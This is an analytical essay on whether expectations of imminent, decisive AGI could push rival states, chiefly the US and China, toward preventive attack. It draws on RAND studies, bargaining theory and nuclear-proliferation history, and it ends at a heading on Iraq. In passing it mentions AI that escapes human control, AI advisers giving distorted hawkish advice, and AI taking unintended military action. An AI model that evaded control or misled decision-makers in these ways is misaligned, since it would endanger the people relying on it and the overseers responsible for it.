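# Does Belief in Imminent AGI Make Conflict Between Rival States More Likely?

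## What is the warning, and who gives it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of tasks. American companies lead the effort to build it, Chinese companies are some way behind, and both governments treat AI as a source of national power. In the past two years, some security analysts, most of them American, have asked how this rivalry might affect peace between the two countries. They worry about what an army could do with AGI, and about what leaders might do before it exists, simply because they expect it.

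The reasoning has five steps:

1. Leaders expect AGI within a few years.
2. They expect it to be decisive: the first state to have it will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. They therefore fear that a hostile rival who gets there first will leave them weaker for good.
4. They think that force, sabotage or economic strangulation could prevent this, at a price they can bear.
5. They act.

The first four steps happen in leaders' minds, and AGI never has to arrive. A government could go through the whole sequence over a machine that nobody ever builds, or over one that turns out to be useful but militarily fairly ordinary. Leaders who dismiss a technology that would overturn the balance of power have no reason to attack anyone over it.

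*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection from RAND, an American research organization, and Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania. Several of its contributors give this warning, though they disagree about much else. The editors write that a disarming first strike with the help of AGI may be "a technical fantasy", but that fear of a rival on the verge of one could still lead to an attack. Karl Mueller, who wrote one of the chapters, argues that what decision-makers believe about the rate of progress toward AGI matters more for stability than the actual rate.

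*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues, however, that China will track American progress closely because its spies are able and American projects are poorly secured. Beijing's beliefs about the consequences of American success should then be fairly accurate. They could still be wrong, because a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will scale to superintelligence.

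The most systematic version of the argument is RAND's. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked how continued rapid progress toward AGI would affect relations between states, leaving aside the technical question of whether AGI is on its way. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, brought a later version of the study to a wider readership in his newsletter on AI research, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). In the passage he quotes, the pressure to attack depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect, how well the various means of prevention would work, what a state would lose by using them, and whether leaders think a clash with the rival is inevitable anyway.

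Step three applies only if leaders already regard the rival as an enemy. Britain, for example, would be unlikely to sabotage an American data center, even if it were sure that the United States would get AGI first, because it does not expect the United States to prey on it.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, a less alarming conclusion than the five steps might suggest. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, retains this finding. They also think an attack is somewhat more likely from a state that already has AGI and wants to preserve its monopoly than from a state trying to prevent someone else's. This is a little surprising, because the five steps seem to describe a state that is behind and afraid. Their strongest warning is that leaders who hold every belief in the chain,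 and who also think they can strike without setting off a general war, "might roll the iron dice", in the words Clark quotes.

### Two beliefs that people run together

Steps one and two contain separate beliefs. The *imminence belief* is that AGI will arrive within a few years. The *decisiveness belief* is that the first state to have AGI will gain a large and lasting advantage over its rivals.

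Suppose two bakeries on the same street hear that a much better oven goes on sale next month. Either can buy one, and a shop that waits until summer loses some customers but then wins them back. The oven is coming soon, but buying it first gives no decisive advantage, so neither baker would cut the other's power cable over it. A baker might at least consider doing so if the town had announced that the first shop to install the oven would hold the only license to sell bread from then on.

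Writers on AI and security often combine the belief that AGI is near with the belief that the first country to get it will gain a lasting advantage. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, sorts the field into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI very soon and expect the first country to get it to hold a lasting, probably permanent, lead. Marathoners expect AI to spread through the economy sector by sector, without AGI by 2030 and possibly without it ever. Skeptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. This scheme has no obvious place for the coherent view that AGI is close but the advantage from it will be short-lived.

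Webster argues that if the sprinters are right, the United States should hoard advanced chips, actively work to stunt Chinese AGI development, and expect Beijing to act aggressively, "even violently". He does not recommend this program for now because he thinks AGI is unlikely in the near term.

A leader who believes AGI would be decisive must also have some advantage in mind. Mueller lists four powers that enthusiasts have claimed for a state with AGI: offensive military and cyber power that no other state can withstand, defenses that hold even against a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools of information control strong enough to reprogram an adversary's politics. The chain requires only that a leader believe a state could get any of these powers, even if it could not, and that the rival's head start will last. Clark notes that if AI diffuses slowly into economies and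 armed forces, states that are behind may feel that they still have time to catch up, and the temptation to attack declines.

The belief that AGI is imminent mostly adds urgency. A leader who expects a decisive technology in thirty years can wait for better intelligence, build their own program, negotiate, or leave the problem to a successor. James Fearon, a political scientist who doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, says his argument does not depend much on timelines. He still finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilizing, because they create a greater risk of panicked responses.

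### What counts as an attack

A *preventive attack* uses force, sabotage or cyberattack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, such as bombing a half-built data center because of what its models might do in three years. A *preemptive attack* is launched because the attacker thinks the enemy is about to attack, such as hitting missiles while their crews prepare to launch them. Mueller points out that preemptive war may be legal, but merely preventive war usually is not.

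Writers still use "preemptive" and "preventive" loosely. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also wrote a chapter of the RAND collection, warns of "preemptive war", but he describes a preventive war, in which a state fights to keep another from ever achieving or deploying a threatening capability. The difference matters because "preemptive" makes an attack sound more like self-defense.

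Economic strangulation works mainly through export controls, which are legal limits on selling or renting advanced chips, chipmaking tools or computing power to a rival. It is neither kind of attack, because Mueller's definition of preventive attack excludes the tools of normal peaceful competition. Step four includes these measures because they can arise from the same fear as a missile strike.

*Deterrence* means persuading an adversary not to attack by making an attack look unlikely to succeed, or too harmful to the attacker to be worth it. Some strategists have proposed a deterrent based on the threat of sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Deterrence is central to Mueller's argument. He reasons that for an AI race to cause war, leaders must first become more interested in using force, and then decide that force is a good idea given the possible consequences for them.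 Most writing on AI and war focuses on the first condition. Mueller thinks most wars don't happen because the second isn't met, and he sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well over AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

*Crisis instability* means that each side in a confrontation has reason to act first rather than wait. Fearon thinks a premeditated nuclear first strike is unlikely, even if a leader believes that AGI has improved the odds of success. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each government fears that the other is about to strike.

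*Superintelligence* is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The term matters here because people switch between it and AGI. Fearon observes that people have made claims about revolutionary military effects for today's AI, AGI and superintelligence, and for convenience he calls all three AGI.

### Who gives it

The warning comes from some people who think AGI is about to arrive, but also from two scholars of international security who don't predict this. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, regards the whole prospect as hype, and Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, declines to forecast at all. Together with Mueller and Brundage, they cover nearly the whole range of opinion on timing.

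| Who | What they expect of AGI | What they fear |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsay | A chance of "approximately zero" that it appears in 2027, 2030 or 2041 | Leaders with great expectations of AI miscalculate and stumble into long wars that it fails to win |
| Weisiger | No view on when it will arrive; doubts that it would be decisive | Leaders who accept inflated claims about AI turn a manageable competition into a dangerous one |
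| Mueller | Not before the 2030s, then more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces | A state attacks a rival's AI effort because its leaders think they are losing the race |
| Brundage | The "digital-only" version by the end of 2027 | A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent strikes first, on incomplete information |

The dates in the middle column do not all refer to the same thing. Lindsay uses "AGI" to mean a single system that exceeds human cognitive abilities in every area. Mueller means AI that does a broad range of important tasks better or more efficiently than people and can also improve itself autonomously. Brundage finds the term too vague to rely on. He predicts instead that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and he takes no position on robots. The disagreement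 over timing is therefore partly about definitions. But Lindsay and Brundage would disagree under any definition, because Lindsay thinks that judgment in war remains as human a function as it was in the Bronze Age.

Brundage and Lindsay also fear different things. Brundage worries that a leader terrified of a rival's AI will attack to stop it. Lindsay worries that a leader who is overconfident about what AI can do will start, or drift into, a war that AI cannot win for him. Lindsay doesn't list a preventive attack on an AI program among his worries, so he is a borderline member of this group. He belongs in it because in his account, too, exaggerated expectations of AI help cause a war before anyone has found out whether they are true.

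Weisiger states the condition most exactly, concluding that the pursuit of military AI will be "politically destabilizing only in the event that leaders buy into claims" that overstate its immediate effect. He bases this on how armies and governments adapt to new weapons, and he thinks the danger comes from leaders mistakenly believing that AI will be decisive. Brundage takes the possibility of a sudden, enormous shift in power far more seriously, so he cannot expect better information to calm leaders. He adds that the Cold War rivals had years to work out ideas such as mutually assured destruction, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months.

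Agreement across such a range of views lends the warning some support, but less than the table might suggest. All four men wrote for Perry World House in the autumn of 2025, as part of a single American conversation in which nobody spoke for Beijing. They also relied on argument, and none of them could point to a government that had attacked a rival over AGI.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller and Brundage, puts full AGI 15 to 30 years off. She locates the danger in the period before it, when rivals cannot judge one another's progress and striking sooner may look better than falling behind. She recommends faster and more open development. By contrast, Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take superintelligence seriously and direct their warning at those who want the United States to race for it. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give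 a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. They argue that, on those same assumptions, the race makes great-power conflict more likely. An American who finds the assumptions convincing has to suppose that a Chinese planner may too.

Something similar has happened in strategy games. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), players whose governments are falling behind in a simulated AI race sometimes take military action to keep the leader from deploying radically transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has been rising. Players don't, however, face the risks that a real government would. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) count an all-out race, driven by expectations of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover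 advantage (the benefit of getting a technology before one's rivals do), as a serious risk to the United States itself.

As Clark saw, this puts people who advise governments in an awkward position. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become is ordinarily good practice, but by RAND's reasoning, each leader they convince might then consider an attack. Some advisers have already gone further than informing leaders. In September 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that a former national security official wanted the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development and to consider strikes on Chinese data centers.

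## Why could expecting AGI make an attack on a rival look rational?

A leader who fears a rival's AGI can still try to make a deal. War harms both sides, so some agreement should leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asks why states ever fight if such a bargain is nearly always available.

Suppose two states quarrel over a canal whose total future income is worth 1. The stronger state would win the canal in a war with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 0.1. The stronger state can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, and the weaker one 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any split that gives the stronger state between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good as war for both, because war would destroy 0.2 that they could have shared.

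Fearon gave two main reasons why states might fail to reach such a bargain. They may disagree about who would win, since each knows things about its own forces that the other doesn't and has reason to bluff. Or they may doubt that the bargain will last. The case for attacking a rival's AI program rests mostly on the second reason, which political scientists call the *commitment problem*. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

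### The commitment problem

Suppose the weaker state is about to acquire a weapon that will reverse the odds of winning a war. This year the stronger state can insist on at least half the canal's income, because its threat to fight is strong. Next year that threat will be nearly worthless, and the other state will be able to demand almost all of the income.

The rising state can see the danger it is in and would gladly promise to keep to this year's split. But once it has the weapon, it will gain by breaking the promise, and no court or police force can make it keep its word. The declining state knows this, so it ignores the promise and counts only on what the rising state hands over this year. If the coming loss is larger than that, the declining state does better by fighting now, although both governments would have preferred a lasting split.

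In Fearon's account, war can start even if neither state is malicious or misinformed and the declining state doesn't expect to be attacked later. The declining state fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately, and traced it to large, rapid shifts in power. A rising state can compensate its neighbor for a slow shift with a series of concessions, but it may have nothing big enough to offer for a sudden one.

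States do keep many agreements, usually because breaking them has consequences. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney uses Ukraine to show what happens when those consequences are too mild. If Ukraine gave up land without security guarantees, it could not rule out Russia coming back for a little more in a few years, and then again. Other countries can punish a treaty-breaker by shunning it and cutting trade and military cooperation, but Delaney considers this only a slight deterrent.

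He thinks the problem is especially severe for advanced AI, because the first country to build superintelligence might outgrow the rest of the world or deploy weapons that no other country can counter. It would then have little to fear from the governments that are supposed to punish it, so only goodwill would make it keep a promise to share the benefits of AGI or never to use AGI for coercion.

A rising state could offer to slow its program, open it to inspection or share the technology. These measures would reduce the shift in power, so the other side would not have to trust a promise about behavior after the shift, but they require a way to check compliance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements and might even let countries make binding commitments. That would ease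 the problem considerably, but most of the help would come after leaders had decided whether to attack.

### A small model of the decision

A simple inequality shows how a belief about AGI can tip the decision. Keep the whole stake at 1. For the canal this is income, but with AGI it is whatever a leader thinks is at issue between the two countries, from terms of trade to national survival. The declining state fights now if

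**p − c > (1 − δ) + δ·E[max(0, p′ − c)]**

The terms mean the following:

- **p** is the declining state's chance of winning if it fights now.
- **c** is what the war would cost it, in the same units as the stake. At c = 0.1, the war costs the state a tenth of everything in dispute.
- **δ** (delta) is the weight the leader puts on the future, meaning every year after this one. This year gets the remaining weight, 1 − δ.
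- **p′** is the state's chance of winning later, after the shift in power.
- **E** means the expected value: an average over the ways AGI might turn out, weighted by how likely the leader thinks each one is.
- **max(0, p′ − c)** is what the state can still obtain later by threatening war. If war would then cost more than it could bring, the threat is empty and the state gets nothing. It doesn't get less than nothing, because it can give in.

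The left side is the value of fighting now. The right side is the best peace the rising state can offer: the entire stake this year, plus whatever the declining state can get in later years with its weakened threat. If even this offer is worth less to the declining state than war, no bargain can prevent the attack.

Let δ be 0.9 and p be 0.6. The state's chance of winning falls to 0.55 if AGI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and to 0.05 if AGI is decisive. Let *q* be the probability the leader assigns to AGI being both decisive and near.

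At c = 0.1, war now is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505 if AGI is ordinary, but only 0.1 if it is decisive, because a state with a 5% chance of winning cannot profitably threaten a war that costs 0.1. Attacking would therefore lose 0.005 if AGI is ordinary, while not attacking would lose 0.4, eighty times as much, if it is decisive. The leader should attack once q passes 0.005 ÷ 0.405, or about 1%.

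The same calculation gives very different answers when the cost of war or the chance of winning changes:

| Chance of winning now (p) | Cost of war (c) | Value of war now | Best peace if AGI is ordinary | Best peace if AGI is decisive | Credence that tips the leader to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.1 | about 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.325 | 0.1 | about 11% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.1 | none |
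| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.505 | 0.1 | about 26% |

If war has a cost of 0.5, even a leader who is certain that AGI will be decisive has no reason to prefer it, since fighting would gain only what the rival could concede this year. Above that cost, the leader's belief about AGI no longer affects the decision. Nuclear retaliation could easily push the cost that high.

In the last row, the cost is low but the state has only an even chance of winning, which raises the threshold from 1% to 26%. In this example, a modest loss of confidence in the attack raises the threshold more than tripling the cost of the war does.

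The percentages are illustrative, not estimates for Washington or Beijing, and the 1% threshold is especially sensitive to the example's assumptions. It is so low because p was already falling from 0.6 to 0.55 and the state was almost indifferent between war and peace before its leader considered decisive AGI. If p started at 0.55, so that ordinary AGI changed nothing, the threshold would be about 14%. The comparison between the two possible mistakes still applies to real cases. A leader doesn't need to think decisive AGI is likely in order to attack if they expect to lose little by attacking mistakenly and to face ruin if they wait mistakenly.

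Because q combines beliefs about AGI's nearness and decisiveness, a change in either belief changes q. A leader who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving soon, and a 50% chance of being decisive if it does, has a q of 15%. In the second row of the table, that is high enough to make war the better choice. If advisers persuade the leader that the chance of early arrival is only 20%, q falls to 10% and peace becomes slightly better than war. They could get a similar result by instead persuading the leader that an early AGI would be less likely to be decisive.

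How much a leader values the future also matters. Suppose a leader cares as much about this year as about all later years together, so that δ is 0.5. At p = 0.6 and c = 0.1, war and this year's share of the stake are both worth 0.5, so no credence in decisive AGI will tip the decision. In this model, farsighted leaders are the ones tempted to attack.

### Where the model flatters the attacker

The model's most generous assumption is that victory stops the shift for good, so the winner takes the whole stake and never has to worry about the rival's AGI again. An attack on an AI program might achieve far less. Engineers could rebuild, and the rival might resume the project with more money and greater hostility toward the attacker. Past preventive attacks on weapons programs make this a serious possibility.

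If half of all victories failed to stop the shift, and those victories were no better than defeats, the effective chance of success would fall from 0.6 to 0.3. At c = 0.1, the leader would then need to be about 75% sure that AGI was near and decisive, instead of 1%.

The model also assumes that the two sides agree about the odds, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often misleading. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems. Both governments could then go to war believing that they had a good chance of winning. This is Fearon's other explanation for war, private information, and it can apply even when the balance of power isn't shifting.

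Finally, in the model, the stronger rival takes everything it can get. It would be strange to expect this between friendly states, which is why Britain has little reason to fear an American AGI. A leader who expects the rival to be reasonably generous should assign peace a higher value than the one on the right side of the inequality.

### Four variables

Three of the four factors in Burdette and Demelash's framework correspond to terms already in the model. The expected shift in power corresponds to the gap between p and p′, the effectiveness of prevention to p, and the cost of prevention to c. The fourth factor, the perceived inevitability of conflict, matters a great deal, but including it requires changing the inequality.

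According to the study, as quoted by Clark, leaders are more likely to attack a rival if they expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages". The odds rise further if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops and adopts AGI first.

Each of these beliefs removes a reason to wait. A military advantage alone might be temporary, because rivals could buy or copy the weapons. Explosive growth would let the leading state keep outspending them. Rapid change would leave them too little time to respond, and if the first-mover advantage were durable, catching up later would not restore the old balance. Some of these beliefs may well be false. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived, while skeptics of sudden change point out that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production.

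**Effectiveness.** A leader who is sure that AGI will be decisive still gains nothing by attacking if the attack won't stop it. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks on a rival's program would stop it. The RAND study recommends making success even less likely. If reaching AGI depends on ever-larger concentrations of computing power, developers could spread out their data centers, harden them and build spares, so that no handful of sites is indispensable. In the model, this lowers p, the attacker's chance of success. The table suggests that these measures could be worthwhile even if they only reduced p from 0.6 to 0.5.

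An air strike puts more money and lives at risk than covert sabotage, and a general war risks more than either, but any of them could escalate. A leader therefore has to estimate the damage from the rival's response as well as the losses from the operation itself. Sabotage may also be less effective, so a government that chooses it to limit its losses might provoke the rival without slowing its AGI development.

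The study's category of inevitability covers two expectations a leader may have: that armed conflict with the rival is coming anyway, or that the rival will make excessive coercive demands once it is stronger. The model already includes these demands as the bad peace that follows the shift in power. But a leader who expects a later war believes that concessions won't prevent it, so the state will have to fight at worse odds and bear the full losses of war.

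In the row of the table where war costs 0.5, no credence is high enough to justify it. That changes if the leader is convinced that war will come next year regardless. If AGI is decisive, waiting then means bearing the same cost for a 5% chance of victory, and the threshold for attacking becomes a credence of 10%. High costs deter a leader who believes peace is possible much more than one who expects to bear them anyway, so talk of an unavoidable showdown with a rival could be dangerous even if nobody's estimate of AGI changed.

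### Why slow diffusion would help

An invention changes the balance of power only when armies and economies adopt it. Clark thinks slow diffusion is safer because countries that are behind can still hope to catch up. In the model, the pace of diffusion matters even to a leader who has no hope of catching up.

Suppose the leader is certain that AGI will reduce the state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.05, and that fighting lowers the state's payoff by 0.1. If the whole fall comes within a year, war is worth 0.5 and peace 0.1, so the leader attacks. If the same fall is spread evenly over ten years, the chance drops by 0.055 a year. After one year it is 0.545 and war would be worth 0.445, so peace now is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.445 = 0.5005, very slightly more than war. The margin in favor of peace widens each later year because the state has less to gain by fighting. An attack is therefore never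 worthwhile during the gradual decline, even though the state ends up just as weak as in the sudden case.

Powell argues that when power shifts in installments, the rising state has to compensate its rival for only one year's loss at a time, which it can usually do. The danger is therefore greatest if AI improves itself so quickly that the military balance changes before anyone can adjust. Clark regards this as the condition that would make preventive attacks more likely. Rendall and colleagues similarly think states would be especially likely to risk war if they could see that a rival's leading AI systems were going through an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI builds better AI and each round of improvement speeds up the next.

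A leader might also have trouble telling a slow shift in power from the start of a fast one. If AI had been spreading gradually for years, a report that a rival's laboratory had automated its own research could persuade the leader that the rest of the shift was about to happen all at once.

### Is the leader or the laggard more likely to attack?

The commitment problem seems to make the state that is behind more likely to attack. But Clark, summing up the RAND study, writes that a country is more likely to attack others to keep them from AGI "if you're in the lead and you believe the technology is immensely powerful".

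The sentence he is explaining does not support the first half of this claim. It covers leaders' beliefs about growth, military advantage, speed and durability, but not their place in the race. The study's general account of preventive attack, which he also quotes, fits a state that is behind at least as well. It describes a state that expects a large shift in power to leave it exposed to a hostile rival, and that thinks force is a worthwhile way to prevent its decline.

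Clark has better support in Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Clark's summary is right if "in the lead" means being the only state with AGI, but too broad if it means being ahead in the race. A state that expects to reach AGI first also expects its position to improve, so it has less reason to fight before then.

The model can help explain why a state that alone has AGI might be tempted to attack. Suppose its monopoly gives it a 90% chance of winning a war at a cost of 0.1, and that this chance will drop to 55% if its rival catches up. The state should attack if it thinks the rival has more than about a 6% chance of catching up, even though the worst outcome of waiting is a return to rough equality. A laggard with an even chance of winning would need a credence of 26% to attack, even though it faces ruin. The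 monopolist's threshold is lower because its attack is much more likely to work.

The monopolist's temptation to attack depends on AGI actually making war so winnable. If it did not, the monopolist would be in roughly the same position as any other state facing an armed rival, and the temptation would mostly disappear. The laggard, however, acts before anyone has seen what AGI can do, so an untested belief can drive it to attack.

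American companies are ahead, but the United States doesn't have a monopoly on AGI in the sense Burdette and Demelash mean, so their finding doesn't predict that Washington is the likelier attacker today. It does suggest that the danger may continue after somebody wins the race, because the winner might start to see every rival program as a threat to what it has just gained.

### What uncertainty does to the decision

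In the model, the leader reduces uncertainty to a single number and acts when that number passes a threshold. Real leaders may respond to uncertainty differently. A separate RAND paper, summarized in the Spanish-language notice *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation to examine when governments would attack a rival's AI program. The paper concludes that uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is.

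A leader who cannot rule out the worst case may attack as a form of insurance, as in the first row of the table. But the evidence may improve within months, and a war started on a false alarm cannot be undone. As long as the leader expects to be able to attack later, waiting to learn more has a value that the inequality leaves out. That value shrinks as the opportunity to attack appears to close, so believing that AGI is near could change a leader's decision even if the leader's other beliefs stayed the same.

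Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, because they have no concrete evidence or experience of it. In the model, these leaders have a q close to zero. Their disbelief might leave governments unprepared for AI that escapes human control, but it may also make preventive war less likely. A dramatic demonstration could change their minds all at once, however, and remove this protection.

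### Six pathways, and reasons to doubt them

Preventive war is only one way in which AI might contribute to a conflict. Burdette and Mueller, with their RAND colleagues Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, described six in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published in July 2025. RAND's *Will AI cause war?* lists them, and they differ in how much they require of the technology:

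| Pathway | How it could contribute to war | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance-of-power shifts | Military or economic gains from AI convince leaders that they have new opportunities for aggression | An AI advantage, or a leader's belief in one |
| Preventive wars | Leaders attack to stop a rival from gaining a large advantage | Only the expectation of the advantage |
| Lower costs of aggression | War takes fewer lives and less equipment, so the barriers to starting one look lower | Capable military AI |
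| Societal destabilization | Economic and social upheaval leads rulers to turn public anger against an enemy abroad | AI that disrupts the economy |
| Accidental actions | AI takes military action that nobody intended, and starts or worsens a crisis | AI in control of weapons or other military systems |
| Decision-making distortions | AI advisers give leaders wrong or very hawkish advice | AI in use at the top of government |

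Several of the other pathways could make preventive war more likely. A leader who already fears a rival's AGI might attack more readily if military AI made the likely losses look small, or if a hawkish AI adviser overstated how close the rival was to building it.

The four researchers nonetheless conclude that these pathways are unlikely to trigger a major war directly. According to RAND's summary, they think the forces that have restrained conflict in the past still apply: leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis procedures provide further protection.

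Not all of these restraints apply to preventive war. Human oversight guards well against a malfunctioning weapon or a bad AI adviser, but in a preventive war the humans in charge have decided to attack. The habit of managing crises is more relevant, though it developed in confrontations where both sides could expect to be about as strong the following year. The main restraint is therefore deterrence, which works by raising c.

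Rendall and colleagues largely accept this. They find it hard to imagine either China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, such as running computers. But they add that states might still *risk* nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

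A step that might lead to war has a lower expected loss than starting one. If war would mean a loss of 0.5, a step with a one-in-five chance of leading to it has an expected loss of 0.1. In the table, that reduction moves a leader from never attacking to attacking at a credence of about 1%, provided that the limited step is as likely as war to stop the rival. That assumption is generous for a blockade or an act of sabotage.

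## How often have states attacked a rival's feared breakthrough?

The best historical evidence on this choice comes from nuclear weapons programs. A government that watches a hostile state build its first bomb expects to lose power, has some idea where the work is happening, and must decide whether to attack, bargain or wait. Governments have faced this decision repeatedly since 1941 and have usually waited.

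Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions on which states attacked the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. The record is thinner than that total suggests, because the attacks hit only four programs: those of Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iran, Israel, the United States and Britain each attacked Iraq's. Most of the attacks also happened during wars that had begun for other reasons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's 2011 Belfer Center brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, counts more strictly and finds "arguably only three" attacks aimed specifically at nuclear infrastructure: the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, and Israel's strikes on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

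States made serious plans to attack at least six other programs but never carried them out. Fuhrmann lists those of China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. In the 1980s India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but her government called it off at the last minute.

### Which programs drew attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) was the first large statistical study of the question. (Sarah Kreps later wrote about the AGI race.) Fuhrmann and Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a state without nuclear weapons, and tested which circumstances made this more likely.

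Attacks on nuclear programs were more likely when the two states had fought before, when the country building the bomb was highly autocratic, or when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. The estimated effect of past fighting was nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code in 2020 and got the same number. This confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the result would hold with different cases or controls.

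*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* reports that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter states from attacking nuclear programs. In the last section's model, the cost of war is the main thing that stops a leader who is convinced that AGI is near and decisive. If leaders facing a feared weapon ignore that cost, the model understates the risk of conflict.

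The study cannot show that leaders would disregard nuclear retaliation, because every target in its data set lacked nuclear weapons. It may also understate how much fear of retaliation deters attacks in general. The data set includes plans as well as attacks, and such fear might deter a government from attacking much more than from drawing up a plan. There were also few attacks to analyze, so a real effect could easily go undetected. Fuhrmann himself later wrote that Washington had refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because the military consequences looked too severe, though he conceded in a note that many such factors had been statistically insignificant.

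### China, 1960–64: the attack that didn't happen

President Kennedy came close to holding both beliefs in the warning about AGI. He expected China to have a bomb within a few years, and one adviser recalled that he thought its first test would probably be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used newly declassified documents to reconstruct how his government responded.

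In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave civilian officials a list of ways to coerce Beijing. The options ranged from propaganda and diplomatic pressure to blockade, sabotage, air attack and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But in the cover memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt military force "unrealistic" and warned that unilateral action could bring retaliation and escalation. The chiefs thought the prospects would be better with Soviet cooperation.

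In July 1963 Kennedy therefore had his envoy Averell Harriman ask whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained. Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but wondered whether the defenders would shoot down the raiders' planes.

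Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was examining how much a Chinese bomb would matter, which nobody had studied properly. He concluded that the bomb would not change the real balance of power in Asia. The United States could devastate China and China could not do the same in return, so Beijing would want its few weapons mainly to deter an attack and would keep avoiding large risks. Robert Komer, a White House aide, saw at once that if Johnson was right, there was "less incentive" to attack.

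Johnson's second study, finished in April 1964, examined the attack itself. American intelligence might not have found all the important sites. A successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years, and China would probably then rebuild underground behind stronger air defenses. China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and much of the world would regard the attack as unprovoked.

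On September 15, 1964, when a Chinese nuclear test was clearly approaching, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that it would be better to let China test than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and he agreed. They left open the options of striking if the United States and China began fighting for some other reason, and of acting jointly with the Soviets. The Soviet ambassador rejected joint action ten days later. China exploded its first nuclear bomb on October 16.

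It is hard to say which reason mattered most. Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the argument, but they also mention the coming election and the president's wish to avoid a wider war over Vietnam. A summary of Robert Johnson's conclusions reached the president's desk, but nobody knows how closely he read it. The government was less willing to attack in September 1964 than in early 1963, even though the bomb was much nearer and officials were surer that it was imminent. They had also become less sure that it would be decisive.

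They were also badly wrong about the program. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they thought they had found a plutonium reactor at Baotou. Baotou was a fuel plant, and the bomb used uranium from an enrichment plant at Lanzhou. Johnson's study described the Lanzhou plant as "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" some months after it had begun producing usable material. Johnson had thought that a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, but that would have left Lanzhou running.

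### Iraq, 1981: the attack that did

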